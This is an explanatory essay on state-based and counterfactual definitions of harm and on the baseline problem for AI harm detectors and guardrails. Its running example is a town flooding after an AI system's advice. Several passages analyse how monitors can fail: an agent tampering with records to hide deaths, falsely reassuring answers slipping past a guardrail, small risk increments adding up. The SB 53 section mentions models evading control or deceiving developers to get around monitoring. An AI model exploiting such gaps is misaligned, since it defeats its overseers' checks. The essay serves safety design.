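# State-based and counterfactual definitions of harm, and the baseline problem in detecting harm from AI

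## What a harm detector reads: states, histories and alternatives

In AI safety, harm detection means working out whether an AI system has done harm or is about to, based on a description of the world or a model's predictions about it. This requires a definition of harm, and existing definitions fall roughly into two families. Under a state-based definition, harm depends only on the condition of the world, such as whether a city is in ruins. Under a counterfactual definition, it depends on how what happened compares with what would have happened otherwise. Mass death seems to fit the state-based family, while manipulation, lost autonomy and lock-in (an arrangement that nobody can later undo) seem to need the comparison. The baseline problem is that somebody has to choose the alternative used in the comparison, and that choice can change the result.

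*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs for AI systems with formal safety guarantees. Each design has three parts: a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. If the statement rules out "harm", its writers have to decide what a harm detector should examine. A harm detector here is any procedure that takes states, histories or model predictions and reports whether a specified harm occurs or is likely.

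Suppose a town follows an AI system's advice for a year. By the end of the year, thirty people have died in a flood, and the council has voted to give the system permanent control of the water supply. A list of who is alive reveals the deaths but not whether the system contributed to them. To find that out, one would need to know what it advised about the levee, whether the council listened and how high the river rose. Any harm from the vote is harder to detect, because a snapshot of the town the next morning would show the taps running and every survivor well. To judge whether the vote was harmful, one might ask if the council could ever reverse it, how the system won it, or how the councillors would have voted if they had been told honestly about their options.

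### The town as a formal model

A world state is a model's full description of how things are at one moment. For the town, it might include the river level, the condition of the levee, who is alive and who controls the pumps. If the model has no variable for a fact, the state omits that fact, even if it matters to the residents.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs: the town in January, the advice the system gave that month, the state that followed, and so on up to the vote. A policy is a rule for acting, which Dalrymple and colleagues define as a function from everything the system has observed and done to a probability distribution over its next action. The same policy can produce many trajectories because the rain differs from year to year.

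A world model predicts which states follow from which actions. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formalism, it takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set so that modellers can leave unknown probabilities open. A world model of the town could estimate how likely the levee is to break by December if the council puts off the repair.

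A usable model of the river cannot track every molecule, so it has to use abstractions, which are coarse variables that summarise many details but keep what is needed to answer a chosen range of questions. For example, temperature, volume and the amount of gas are enough to predict a gas's pressure. "The river level at the bridge" is a good abstraction because whether the levee holds depends on little else. "The council controls the water supply" also summarises many details, in this case contracts, passwords, staff and habits of deference, but it is much less clear which of them can be left out.

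The choice of variables also affects what can be blamed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a drunk eighteen-year-old who dies in a single-vehicle accident. A road engineer may point to the sharp curve, a politician to the drinking age and a psychologist to a recent breakup, and a suitable model can support each explanation. Similarly, if a model of the town has no variable for the system's advice, nobody can use it to trace the flood to that advice.

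### Four things a definition may depend on

The simplest definitions of harm depend only on the current state. If thirty residents are dead, for example, a detector that counts the living will register this without a history or a forecast.

Others depend on what can still be reached from the state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines reachability formally. In the undiscounted version, the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from *x* to *y*. In the vote example, it is the probability that the town ever runs its own water again if the council follows the plan most likely to achieve that. If this probability is zero, the vote has locked the town in. That is a fact about the town's present state, given how the world works, but a detector can't read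 it from a snapshot. It needs a world model that is accurate about futures the town may never try.

A process-based definition of harm depends on how the outcome came about, whatever the alternative would have been. If the system won the vote with forged flood forecasts, it did harm under a definition that counts forgery as harm, even if honest forecasts would also have won the vote. Under a counterfactual definition, which depends on what would have happened otherwise, the system did no harm in that case, because the outcome for the town would have been the same.

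*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes a related distinction between causal and counterfactual accounts of harm. On causal accounts, a decision harms a person if it is a cause of harm. On counterfactual accounts, it harms her if she would have been better off without it. Causal accounts are hard to classify as about either process or comparison, since the usual way to test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. A rule against forged forecasts is clearly about process, because the year's log is enough to determine whether the system broke it.

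The usual contrast between state-based and counterfactual definitions hides these differences. It groups the current state with the states that can still be reached, although only reachability requires a world model. It also groups how an outcome came about with what would have happened otherwise, although the process can be judged from the log of one year, while a counterfactual judgment depends on a year that never took place.

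Computer scientists who build run-time monitors have a precise version of that last gap. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) defines a trace property as one that each execution of a system satisfies or violates independently of any other execution. "The system never forges a forecast" is an example. A hyperproperty relates two or more executions, and observation may never be enough to check it. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) give an example from security, the requirement that every execution of a program look to an outsider like some execution that began in a public state. A monitor that only observes can never report a violation of this requirement, because a matching execution may still appear later.

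Their remedy is to let the specification supply a "generator", a function that constructs the missing runs for the monitor to compare with the real one. Some specifications refer to runs that the system will never produce, such as an idealised version of what it did. Chalupa and colleagues write about security and concurrent programs, but a counterfactual definition of harm has the same structure. The actual year is the observed run, and whoever writes the definition has to supply a way to construct the alternative year.

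### Running the year again

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the council had repaired the levee, the thirty people who died would be alive. The baseline is the state or course of events that we compare with the actual one. In this example, it is the year as it would have gone with the repair. When a baseline replaces something the agent did with another action, that other action is called the default action, and it is often to do nothing.

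We can imagine that other year in two ways, and they give different answers. Suppose the worn levee gives way if the river rises above 4 metres, and a repaired one would give way only above 5. The river passes 4 metres in 10% of years and 5 metres in 2%. In March the system advises the council to put off the repair. The council does so, and the levee breaks.

One way to estimate whether repairing the levee would have saved the town is to rerun the year with the levee repaired and new random weather. The levee then holds in 98% of runs. Another way is to keep the actual weather and change only the repair. If a gauge recorded 4.6 metres, the repaired levee would have held; if it recorded 5.5, the levee would have broken anyway. Without a gauge, one has to infer the river's height from the break. The river must have passed 4 metres, which happens in ten years out of a hundred, and in eight of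 those ten it stays below 5. So the chance that the repair would have saved the town is 80%. The 98% figure is too high for this particular flood because it includes years when the river stays below 4 metres, which the break rules out.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, draw the same line in medicine. What to expect from a treatment is a forward-looking question. Whether a patient who died in hospital would have lived under different care is a retrospective one, and they answer it in three steps: infer the chance events from the recorded episode, change the action, and run the model forward with those same chance events. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets this out for every step along an observed path, which is what a whole year of advice would call for. (A Markov decision process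 is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance.)

A person could have measured the river level, but most of the chance variables in such models cannot be measured. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that several combinations of values for these variables can produce the same observed step, so the counterfactual has no unique answer.

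Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe models in which the actual and counterfactual worlds share some variables while others vary independently in each. They call the choice of which variables to share "a matter of imagination rather than science". Their example is the lawsuits that US states brought against tobacco companies over the health costs of keeping quiet about the dangers of smoking. With honest warnings, people would have smoked less and lived longer, and their longer lives might well have cost the health services more, in which case the companies' silence saved the states money. The lawsuits seemed to require a comparison with a world in which people lived exactly as long as they in fact did, but in better health. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), discussing the same cases, treats this choice of comparator as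 a matter of policy.

The alternative conduct also has to be chosen. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper on chatbots that people use for company, uses two baselines: a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. For the town, these baselines could easily lead to different conclusions. Suppose that the engineer who held the job before the system would also have put off the repair. Then the advice made no difference to the flood compared with a year without the system, but it probably led to thirty deaths compared with a year in which a better system urged the repair. Researchers working on impact measures, which are penalties for changing the world too much, have tried other baselines, including the state in which the agent started.

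### Three uses of a definition

How much of this a detector needs depends on how its verdict will be used. Raising an alarm requires the least. If people are drowning, somebody should act before anyone works out whether the system, the council or the rain was the cause. An alarm for the water vote requires more, because it has to go off when the town can no longer get its water back, and detecting that takes a world model. Neither alarm needs to identify what caused the harm.

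Whether to attribute the harm to an agent is a separate question. Dawid and Musio discuss a suit that more than three thousand women brought against the drug company Pfizer in 2014, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. One of the women, Juanita, took 80 mg a day for three years and developed the disease. Both facts are known, so the only open question is whether the drug caused her diabetes. Even stating that question requires a comparison, such as 80 mg rather than 40 mg, or three years rather than two. The court separated this question from the general one of whether Lipitor can cause diabetes. It thought the general claim worth considering only for the 80 mg dose, and found that the women in the test cases had not established that the drug caused their own diabetes. Likewise, a study of a hundred towns might show that the system's advice raises the risk of flooding without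 showing whether it caused this flood.

The third use is to penalise an action or block it, and blocking has to happen before anyone knows how things turn out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that rejects an action when its probability of harm is too high. In their simplest illustration harm is a property of the next state, and the probability of harm from taking action *a* in state *s* is

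P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The world model supplies the first factor and the definition of harm supplies the second. If a flooded town counts as harmed and a dry one does not, the formula gives 10% for putting off the repair and 2% for making it, and a guardrail with a limit of 5% would stop the system from advising delay. There is no counterfactual anywhere in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues spend most of their effort on a different difficulty, that nobody knows which world model is the true one, and they bound the risk by searching for a theory that is cautious but still plausible. Their method does not depend on this definition of harm. It accepts any definition that yields a yes-or-no event.

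Researchers disagree about whether a guardrail can always decide what to block without using counterfactuals. Dawid and Musio hold that a decision requires studying what an intervention will do, and that only attribution needs counterfactual concepts. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, want an agent to weigh counterfactual harm before it acts. They point out that two treatments can have the same recovery rate although only one of them kills patients who would have lived without it, and that doctors prefer the other. The disagreement is about what a decision should take into account. Forecasts are enough if only the chances of each outcome matter. But if it also matters whether the patient died of the disease or of the treatment, a guardrail needs the same counterfactual information as attribution, and needs it before the action is taken.

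## Death and destruction as properties of a world state

A state-based definition of harm can be written as a set of bad states. The designer chooses which of the states a world model can represent belong in the set, such as every state in which thirty or more residents of a town have drowned. Harm has occurred if the current state is in the set.

Many definitions have unclear edges, so a designer may prefer to give each state a probability of harm. In their 2024 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways to do this. If the state contains a variable that records whether harm occurred, the probability is 1 or 0. If it doesn't, they suggest that a language model with knowledge of human preferences could judge the state from its other features, though perhaps unreliably. For a resident on life support, the model might return 0.5 because it is unclear whether the definition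 covers her.

An agent could defeat a state-based definition of harm by reaching an unusual state in which people have died but the record shows no harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which the harm variable tracks actual harm and one in which it tracks recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data will not help to identify the right one. They suggest keeping both theories under consideration and counting tampering with the records as a harm in itself, so that a system could avoid even the first instance of tampering.

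### Why death seems to need only a snapshot

One of the four premises in the case for reading death off the world state is that death lasts. If thirty residents drown in a flood in March, they are still dead in December, so a detector run in December would count the same thirty deaths as one run on the night of the flood. In a Markov model, the states in which at least thirty people have drowned form an absorbing set, which a trajectory can enter but never leave. The present state therefore shows whether at least thirty people have ever drowned.

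Destruction is less permanent than death. If a town rebuilds its destroyed houses within five years, a snapshot from the sixth year shows sound houses. To detect the damage at that point, the designer has to include a record of it in the state, and an agent can tamper with records.

Another premise is that a death leaves many independent traces, such as a body, a certificate, an unclaimed pension and a family who know. Somebody who wanted to hide thirty deaths would have to remove all of these traces. But traces are of little use until someone gathers them, and it is usually much easier to establish that someone has died than why. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported a cause to WHO for about 21 million of those deaths, and the information about the cause was meaningful for only about 12 million.

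The case also assumes that "dead" keeps its meaning when modellers refine the model. Suppose they replace a coarse model of the town with one that tracks organs and cells. "Alive" now summarises thousands of variables. A few patients on ventilators become hard to classify, but nearly everyone else stays in the same category. "The council controls the water supply" might be less stable, because a finer model could show that the council holds the contract while the system holds the passwords. Damage in dollars is somewhere in between, because it depends on prices and on what counts as property.

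The premise that contrasts most with counterfactual definitions is that a death can be identified without considering an alternative history. After a flood, for example, people can count the drowned without working out whether a repaired levee would have saved them. Many philosophers hold that death is bad for a person because of the life she would otherwise have had. That comparison explains why her death is a harm, but a detector can register the death without it.

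### Slow deaths

The last premise holds when thirty people drown in one night, but it is much weaker when people die slowly from causes that also kill people in normal years.

Suppose that about 100 residents die in an ordinary year. A detector that goes off at thirty deaths of any kind would go off about every four months, so the definition has to include either the cause of death or a short time period. Now suppose the system recommends a cheaper way to treat the drinking water, and ten more people than usual die of ordinary illnesses. The state includes all 110 deaths, but nothing in it distinguishes the extra ten from the rest. The total would not look unusual either, because if deaths are independent chance events, a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100) from year to year.

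Public health researchers deal with this by estimating excess mortality, which is the number of deaths in a crisis minus the number expected under normal conditions. In the largest recent example, the COVID-19 pandemic, countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO for 2020 and 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths for the same two years at 14.83 million (95% interval 13.23 to 16.58 million), which is 2.74 times the reported number. WHO's newer figures, through the end of 2023, are 22.1 million excess deaths and 7.0 million reported ones.

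The gap has several causes. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that health systems generally do not list COVID-19 as the cause of death without a positive test, and that doctors have no universal rule for when to attribute an infected person's death to the virus. The excess also includes people who never caught the virus but died because the pandemic disrupted health services.

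Excess mortality is also a net figure. In France, the estimated excess was smaller than the number of reported COVID-19 deaths. This can happen if some of the people who died of the virus would have died within the same two years anyway, or if deaths from other causes fell. The world state includes the deaths of people who would have died anyway and of those who would not, and only the comparison with expected deaths distinguishes them.

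Where researchers know exactly how many people died, the remaining uncertainty about excess deaths comes from the expected number, which Msemburi and colleagues call counterfactual. For Germany, their standard method gave an excess of 195,000 deaths, with a 95% interval from 161,000 to 229,000. The method had scaled up the German figures for 2016 to 2018 because the records seemed incomplete, and this created an artificial dip in 2019. The curve they fitted to past deaths followed the dip, so the expected number for the pandemic years was too low. When they used the unadjusted data and a straight line, the excess fell to 122,000, with an interval from 101,000 to 143,000, which does not overlap the first. These intervals cover the uncertainty within one way of constructing the baseline, but they can miss the error from choosing the wrong one.

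No plausible error in the expected number of deaths could hide a large enough catastrophe, such as one that killed half of a country's population in a month. But the COVID-19 pandemic was far smaller. WHO estimates that global deaths were 17.9% above the expected level at the pandemic's peak in 2021. An AI system with similar effects could kill millions of people through ordinary illnesses, and a detector without a baseline might miss most of those deaths.

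### Earthquakes and attacks

A definition that depends only on the state also leaves out who or what caused it. If a levee breaks and thirty people drown, the outcome meets the definition whether an earthquake or a saboteur broke the levee.

If the state included a log of everyone's actions, a detector could find the saboteur's visit to the levee. But to conclude that he killed thirty people, and not just that he damaged the levee, it would need an account of causation, since the river might have been about to break through anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues face this problem when they consider a rule that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. They write that specifying the rule formally requires formal definitions of both harm and causation, and that neither is easy to give.

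Natural disasters cause a different problem for a guardrail that has to block actions in advance. Suppose a deadly earthquake has a 6% chance of hitting a town this year, whatever the system does. A guardrail that rejects every action with more than a 5% probability of harm will reject all of them, including doing nothing. Even if the forecast is accurate, it doesn't help in choosing between actions.

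This problem does not come up in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 experiment, because only the agent's choices can cause harm in their test environment. The agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown payoffs, and the environment "explodes" if a payoff exceeds a threshold. A guardrail rejects any option whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a fixed limit. If it rejects all ten, the episode ends without an explosion.

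The experiment showed another weakness of fixed limits. With a limit of 10%, even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities had a high rate of explosions. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, and an agent that runs a 10% risk in every round has about a 93% chance of causing an explosion over 25 rounds (1 − 0.9²⁵). So a limit that looks strict for one action may still allow a very high total risk over a whole deployment.

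### What California's law adds to the body count

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI catastrophes face the same questions, and California's law combines several kinds of definition. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", so it has to define the term.

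The definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. On its own, this threshold would be close to a set of bad states, and an earthquake could meet it. The law also requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will "materially contribute" to the harm, which makes causation part of the definition.

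The definition also requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Because of the single-incident requirement, slow deaths from bad water treatment would probably fall outside the definition, even if there were thousands of them.

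The law excludes risks from information that a model gives out if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. For example, it excludes the risk from a model giving out a recipe for a poison if someone could have found the recipe in a library. The baseline for this exclusion is a world in which the person has to look the information up elsewhere.

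An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 victims and included the clause on material contribution, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis shows that by September 2025 the threshold had been lowered to 50 and the clause remained.

The law also defines "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include losing control of a model, if this causes even one death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

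Of the three uses of a definition, a state-based reading of death and destruction is sufficient on its own only for raising an alarm, and it works best when the losses are sudden and large. Attributing the losses also requires an account of causation. Blocking actions requires a forecast for each action, and a fixed limit on that forecast works only while the background risk is well below the limit.

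### Comparing an answer with silence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that does not need the background risk to be low. The guardrail is part of a design called Scientist AI, built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true and is supposed to have no goals of its own. Ordinary software around the Predictor decides whether to release each answer or return "noprediction".

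The Predictor's answers can do harm even if it never acts. If the town asks how likely the levee is to hold and gets a high probability, it may put off the repair. The software therefore has the Predictor estimate the probability of a harmful event H before releasing an answer.

The designer chooses the event H and can state it in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues assume no particular mathematical definition of harm, and they leave open whether designers will choose the right event. They remark that a definition of harm able to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably already solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

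Some of their examples of H are more than sets of bad states. In one, the system has caused a single actor to end up with economic, computational or political resources above a specified threshold. Like the California law, this example combines a threshold with a causal requirement. Another example is severe mental-health harm to a number of "initially healthy" users of a chatbot, which depends on their earlier health as well as their current health.

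The guardrail then compares the probability of H if the answer goes out with the probability if the system abstains:

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of the event, so Δ is how much the answer adds to the log-odds of harm. The software withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α.

Suppose that an answer raises the risk from 1% to 3%. The odds go from 1/99 to 3/97, and the log-odds from −4.60 to −3.48, which is a rise of about 1.12. Now suppose that another answer raises the risk from 50% to 60%. The odds go from 1 to 1.5, and the log-odds from 0 to 0.41. With α at 0.5, the guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second. A guardrail with a fixed 5% limit would do the reverse:

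| Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it answers | Rise in log-odds | Fixed limit of 5% | Excess limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | releases | withholds |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | withholds | releases |
| 6% | 6% | 0 | withholds | releases |

The last row, the town with the earthquake risk, shows why the comparison is needed. Withholding the answer would not make the earthquake any less likely. With the comparison, the guardrail blocks an answer only if the answer itself makes harm more likely. If nothing the system releases can affect H, no answer counts as dangerous, however likely H is.

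This requires less than a full counterfactual, which would involve inferring how high the river rose in an actual flood and then rerunning that flood with a different answer. The two probabilities are forecasts about the same moment, one for each action the system might take. The designer still has to choose a default action, which in this case is to say nothing.

### What the comparison lets through

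The first two rows of the table show that measuring risk in log-odds can make the guardrail withhold an answer that adds fewer expected deaths than one it releases. If H is the drowning of thirty people, the withheld answer would have added 0.6 expected deaths (2% of thirty), and the released one adds 3. For small risks, a rise in log-odds is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the two risks, so an answer that triples a one-in-a-million risk scores about 1.10, almost the same as one that raises the risk from 1% to 3%. The guardrail is therefore strict about rare catastrophes and more lenient when the risk is already high.

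Using silence as the default causes a different kind of error. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option, but note that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. Suppose the river is rising and the town asks whether to evacuate. Without an answer, people stay at home and face a 30% risk of drowning. A falsely reassuring answer also keeps them at home, so it adds no risk and the guardrail releases it, although an honest answer would have saved lives. The assumption is harder to make for an agent that acts in the world, because stopping halfway through a task can be dangerous. For agents, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action or policy but don't specify one. Researchers on impact measures have had similar trouble with inaction as a baseline.

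Many small increases can also add up. With a threshold of 0.1 and a starting risk of 1%, an answer that adds just under 0.1 to the log-odds raises the risk to about 1.1%, and the guardrail releases it. If the guardrail releases fifty such answers in a row and each adds the same amount, the log-odds rise by almost 5 in total and the risk ends up near 60%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second test for the whole deployment. They compare the probability of H under everything the guarded system releases with its probability under a policy of never answering. The difference has to stay below a separate limit, A_safe. Passing the first test for every answer does not guarantee passing the second, which they say designers have to check or assume even with an ideal Predictor. One option is to divide the total among the answers, so that a total limit of 1 would allow 0.02 for each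 of fifty answers. That works only if designers can show how the individual increases combine, and they leave most of the details to future work.

The excess over silence also determines which Predictors count as dangerous in the paper's main theorem. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with never answering. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

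P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among Predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The bound follows easily from these definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether C and R are actually small, and nobody can compute either directly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their chatbot example, a Predictor would have to misjudge about 100 risky replies for each of 100 users. If each of the 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance of going in the dangerous direction, the chance that all of them would is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independent errors.

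This argument fits slow manipulation better than it fits the levee, because it is explicitly about harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and one wrong answer about the levee might be enough to drown thirty people. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the Predictor has too little data about the levee, it may underestimate how much a reassuring answer adds to the risk, and the guardrail will release the answer.

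## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Moral philosophers usually judge whether a past event was harmful by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing an answer with silence before releasing it applies the same idea to forecasts. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Richens and colleagues describe this as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Its defenders include Joel Feinberg, Justin Klocksiem and Neil Feit.

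The account needs some measure of how well a person's life goes. Suppose the theft of her car leaves a woman at 60 on such a scale. If she would otherwise have been at 75, the theft harmed her by 15 points. If she would have been at 50, perhaps because the car's brakes were about to fail, the theft benefited her by 10. "On balance" means that every consequence counts, including lucky ones.

### Why death is bad for the person who dies

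One of the account's main attractions is that it explains what is bad about death. A dead person feels no pain and may not be in any condition at all, so it is hard to say that she is in a bad one. The comparative account avoids this problem by comparing the life she had with the longer life she would have had. If a flood kills a woman of 30 who would have lived happily to 80, she loses fifty good years. If it kills a man of 90 who would have died of cancer a week later, he loses only a week, and if that week would have been agony, the account may imply that the flood did him no harm.

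A detector can count both deaths without comparing them with what would have happened otherwise, so death can be easy to detect even if its badness depends on that comparison. But it couldn't tell that one person lost fifty years and the other a week without forecasting how long, and how well, each would have lived.

The counterfactual account also covers losses that leave a person comfortable. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a thief steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot. She is still rich, so a detector that flags only people in bad states would miss the harm.

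### Rival accounts, and a clash of terms

On the temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before. This suits a detector because it requires only two snapshots, with no estimate of what would otherwise have happened. But it gives the wrong answer when things were already changing. A patient with a degenerative disease may be weaker after a year on a drug that slowed the disease, even though the drug helped her. If someone hides a letter offering a woman a job, she is no worse off than she was the day before, but she has lost the job. Death is also a problem, because the account needs a level of well-being for the dead person to compare with her earlier one.

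Non-comparative accounts define harm as causing a person to be in a state that is bad in itself. Elizabeth Harman's version, which Richens and colleagues quote, lists "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". This is close to a set of bad states with a causal requirement added. The account is strongest in cases like Seana Shiffrin's rescue example, in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river by the arm and accidentally breaks it. Betty would have drowned otherwise, so on the comparative account the rescue did not harm her, but Shiffrin holds that it did. Klocksiem points out that it seems possible to rescue someone from drowning without breaking her arm, so a defender of the comparative account can say that the rescue helped Betty but the way Veronica gripped her arm harmed her.

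Richens and colleagues object that non-comparative accounts do not explain how to establish that an action caused a bad state, and that the formal methods for doing so rely on counterfactuals. They also object that these accounts do not count the lottery winner as harmed, because having half a jackpot is not bad in itself.

In *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008), the philosopher Matthew Hanser uses "state-based" differently, for any account on which suffering harm consists in being in a bad state, whether the state is bad in itself or only bad compared with another. The counterfactual comparative account is therefore state-based in Hanser's sense, although its verdicts depend on events that never took place. Hanser's own account is event-based, and holds that a person suffers harm by losing some of a basic good or by being prevented from gaining it. Richens and colleagues object that this event-based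 account does not attribute the loss to anything, so it can't distinguish patients whom a doctor killed from patients who died of their disease.

### When the victim would have died anyway

The best-known objection to the comparative account concerns preemption, in which one cause produces a bad outcome before another can. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps are close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone mistakenly bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so on the comparative account the bombing harmed them only by shortening their lives slightly, a conclusion almost nobody would accept.

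The philosopher Ben Bradley makes the same point with a stranger case. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him if he had been alive. The heart attack therefore shortened his life by only a millisecond, but it seems to have harmed him a great deal.

Feit replies in *Plural Harm* (2015) that two or more events can together harm a person even if none of them does so individually. Batman would have lived if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had happened. This is enough for an alarm, which only needs to detect that something terrible happened to him. It is less useful for attribution, because the refugees' families want to know what the drone did, and they would learn only that the drone and the rebels jointly harmed the refugees.

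Another difficulty is that "had it not occurred" does not always pick out one alternative. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't done that, he would have sprayed both, though he could also have left Batman alone. Spraying one eye left Batman better off than he would otherwise have been, but worse off than if the Joker had left him alone.

### Harming and failing to help

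Bradley's other main objection concerns omissions. In his example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the comparative account Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. If failing to benefit counts as harm, everyone harms a great many people all the time, and a detector using this definition would flag harm constantly.

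A defender of the counterfactual account can accept that Batman caused harm and explain why this sounds wrong. Perhaps people hear "harmed" as an accusation, and Batman did nothing blameworthy. Feit takes up the problem in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2019). Bradley instead concludes that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

People who write rules for machines don't really have that option, since regulators already use the word. Beckers and colleagues count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Like Richens and colleagues, they try to rescue the concept by defining it in a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine each one from its causes. Both groups add a default, which the original account lacks.

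### Making the default action part of the question

Richens and colleagues compare what the agent did with a particular default action, which the person asking about harm has to supply. If the agent took action *a* and the outcome was *y*, the harm compared with the default action is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y*\* that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good each outcome is for the person. The probability takes into account everything that the actual outcome reveals about chance events, such as how high the river rose. The "max" means that cases in which the default would have turned out worse add nothing to the harm. Those cases count towards a separate total for benefit.

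In the levee example, thirty people died, and a repaired levee would have had an 80% chance of holding. If U is minus the number of deaths and the default is to repair, the harm is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0, or 24 expected deaths. If the default is to put off the repair, as the previous engineer would have done, the actual and alternative years are the same and the harm is zero.

This resolves the golf clubs case. Batman has no obligation to give the clubs away, so the default is that he keeps them, and keeping them does no harm. If a clerk in a golf shop refuses to hand over clubs that Robin has already paid for, the default is to hand them over, and the refusal harms him. Similarly, suppose a patient dies because nobody treated him. A doctor who ignored clinical guidelines and left him untreated has harmed him, because the natural default for the doctor is the standard treatment, but a passing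 stranger who did not treat him has done him no harm, because the natural default for the stranger is no treatment.

Cases of preemption require an additional choice. Suppose a thief takes Robin's clubs, and a second thief would have taken them a moment later. If the default action for the first thief is "no theft", Robin still loses his clubs, because the second thief takes them. Richens and colleagues therefore let the person assessing harm ignore some of the paths by which an action has its effects. If we hold the second thief's behaviour at what it actually was, stealing nothing, then Robin would have kept his clubs without the first theft, so that theft harmed him.

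Richens and colleagues do not think we should always hold other people's behaviour fixed when we ask what would have happened. They give two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a pickpocket takes $1 from a man who has $2, which scares off a second pickpocket who would have taken both. In the other, a woman shoots a captive dead because his captor is about to torture him to death. If we hold the behaviour of the second pickpocket and the captor fixed, both the first pickpocket and the shooter did harm, but neither did if we let it vary. Richens and colleagues want to conclude that the first pickpocket harmed his victim and the shooter did not, so they hold it fixed only in the first story. In their view, holding it fixed measures the harm an act does directly, while letting it vary measures the harm it does in total.

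### Default utility and actual causes

Beckers and colleagues instead put the default on the outcome. Their model includes a default utility, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An event harms her if it meets two conditions:

- She ends up below the default utility.
- The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused her actual outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if the same alternative would not in fact have left her worse off.

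"Caused" here has a technical meaning from Halpern's work on actual causation. In Halpern's test, we remove an event to see whether the outcome changes, and we may hold some other variables at their actual values. In Bradley's example, the model has separate variables for whether the heart attack killed Batman and whether the cannonball did. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball does not kill him, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and since he could expect to be alive, it harmed him.

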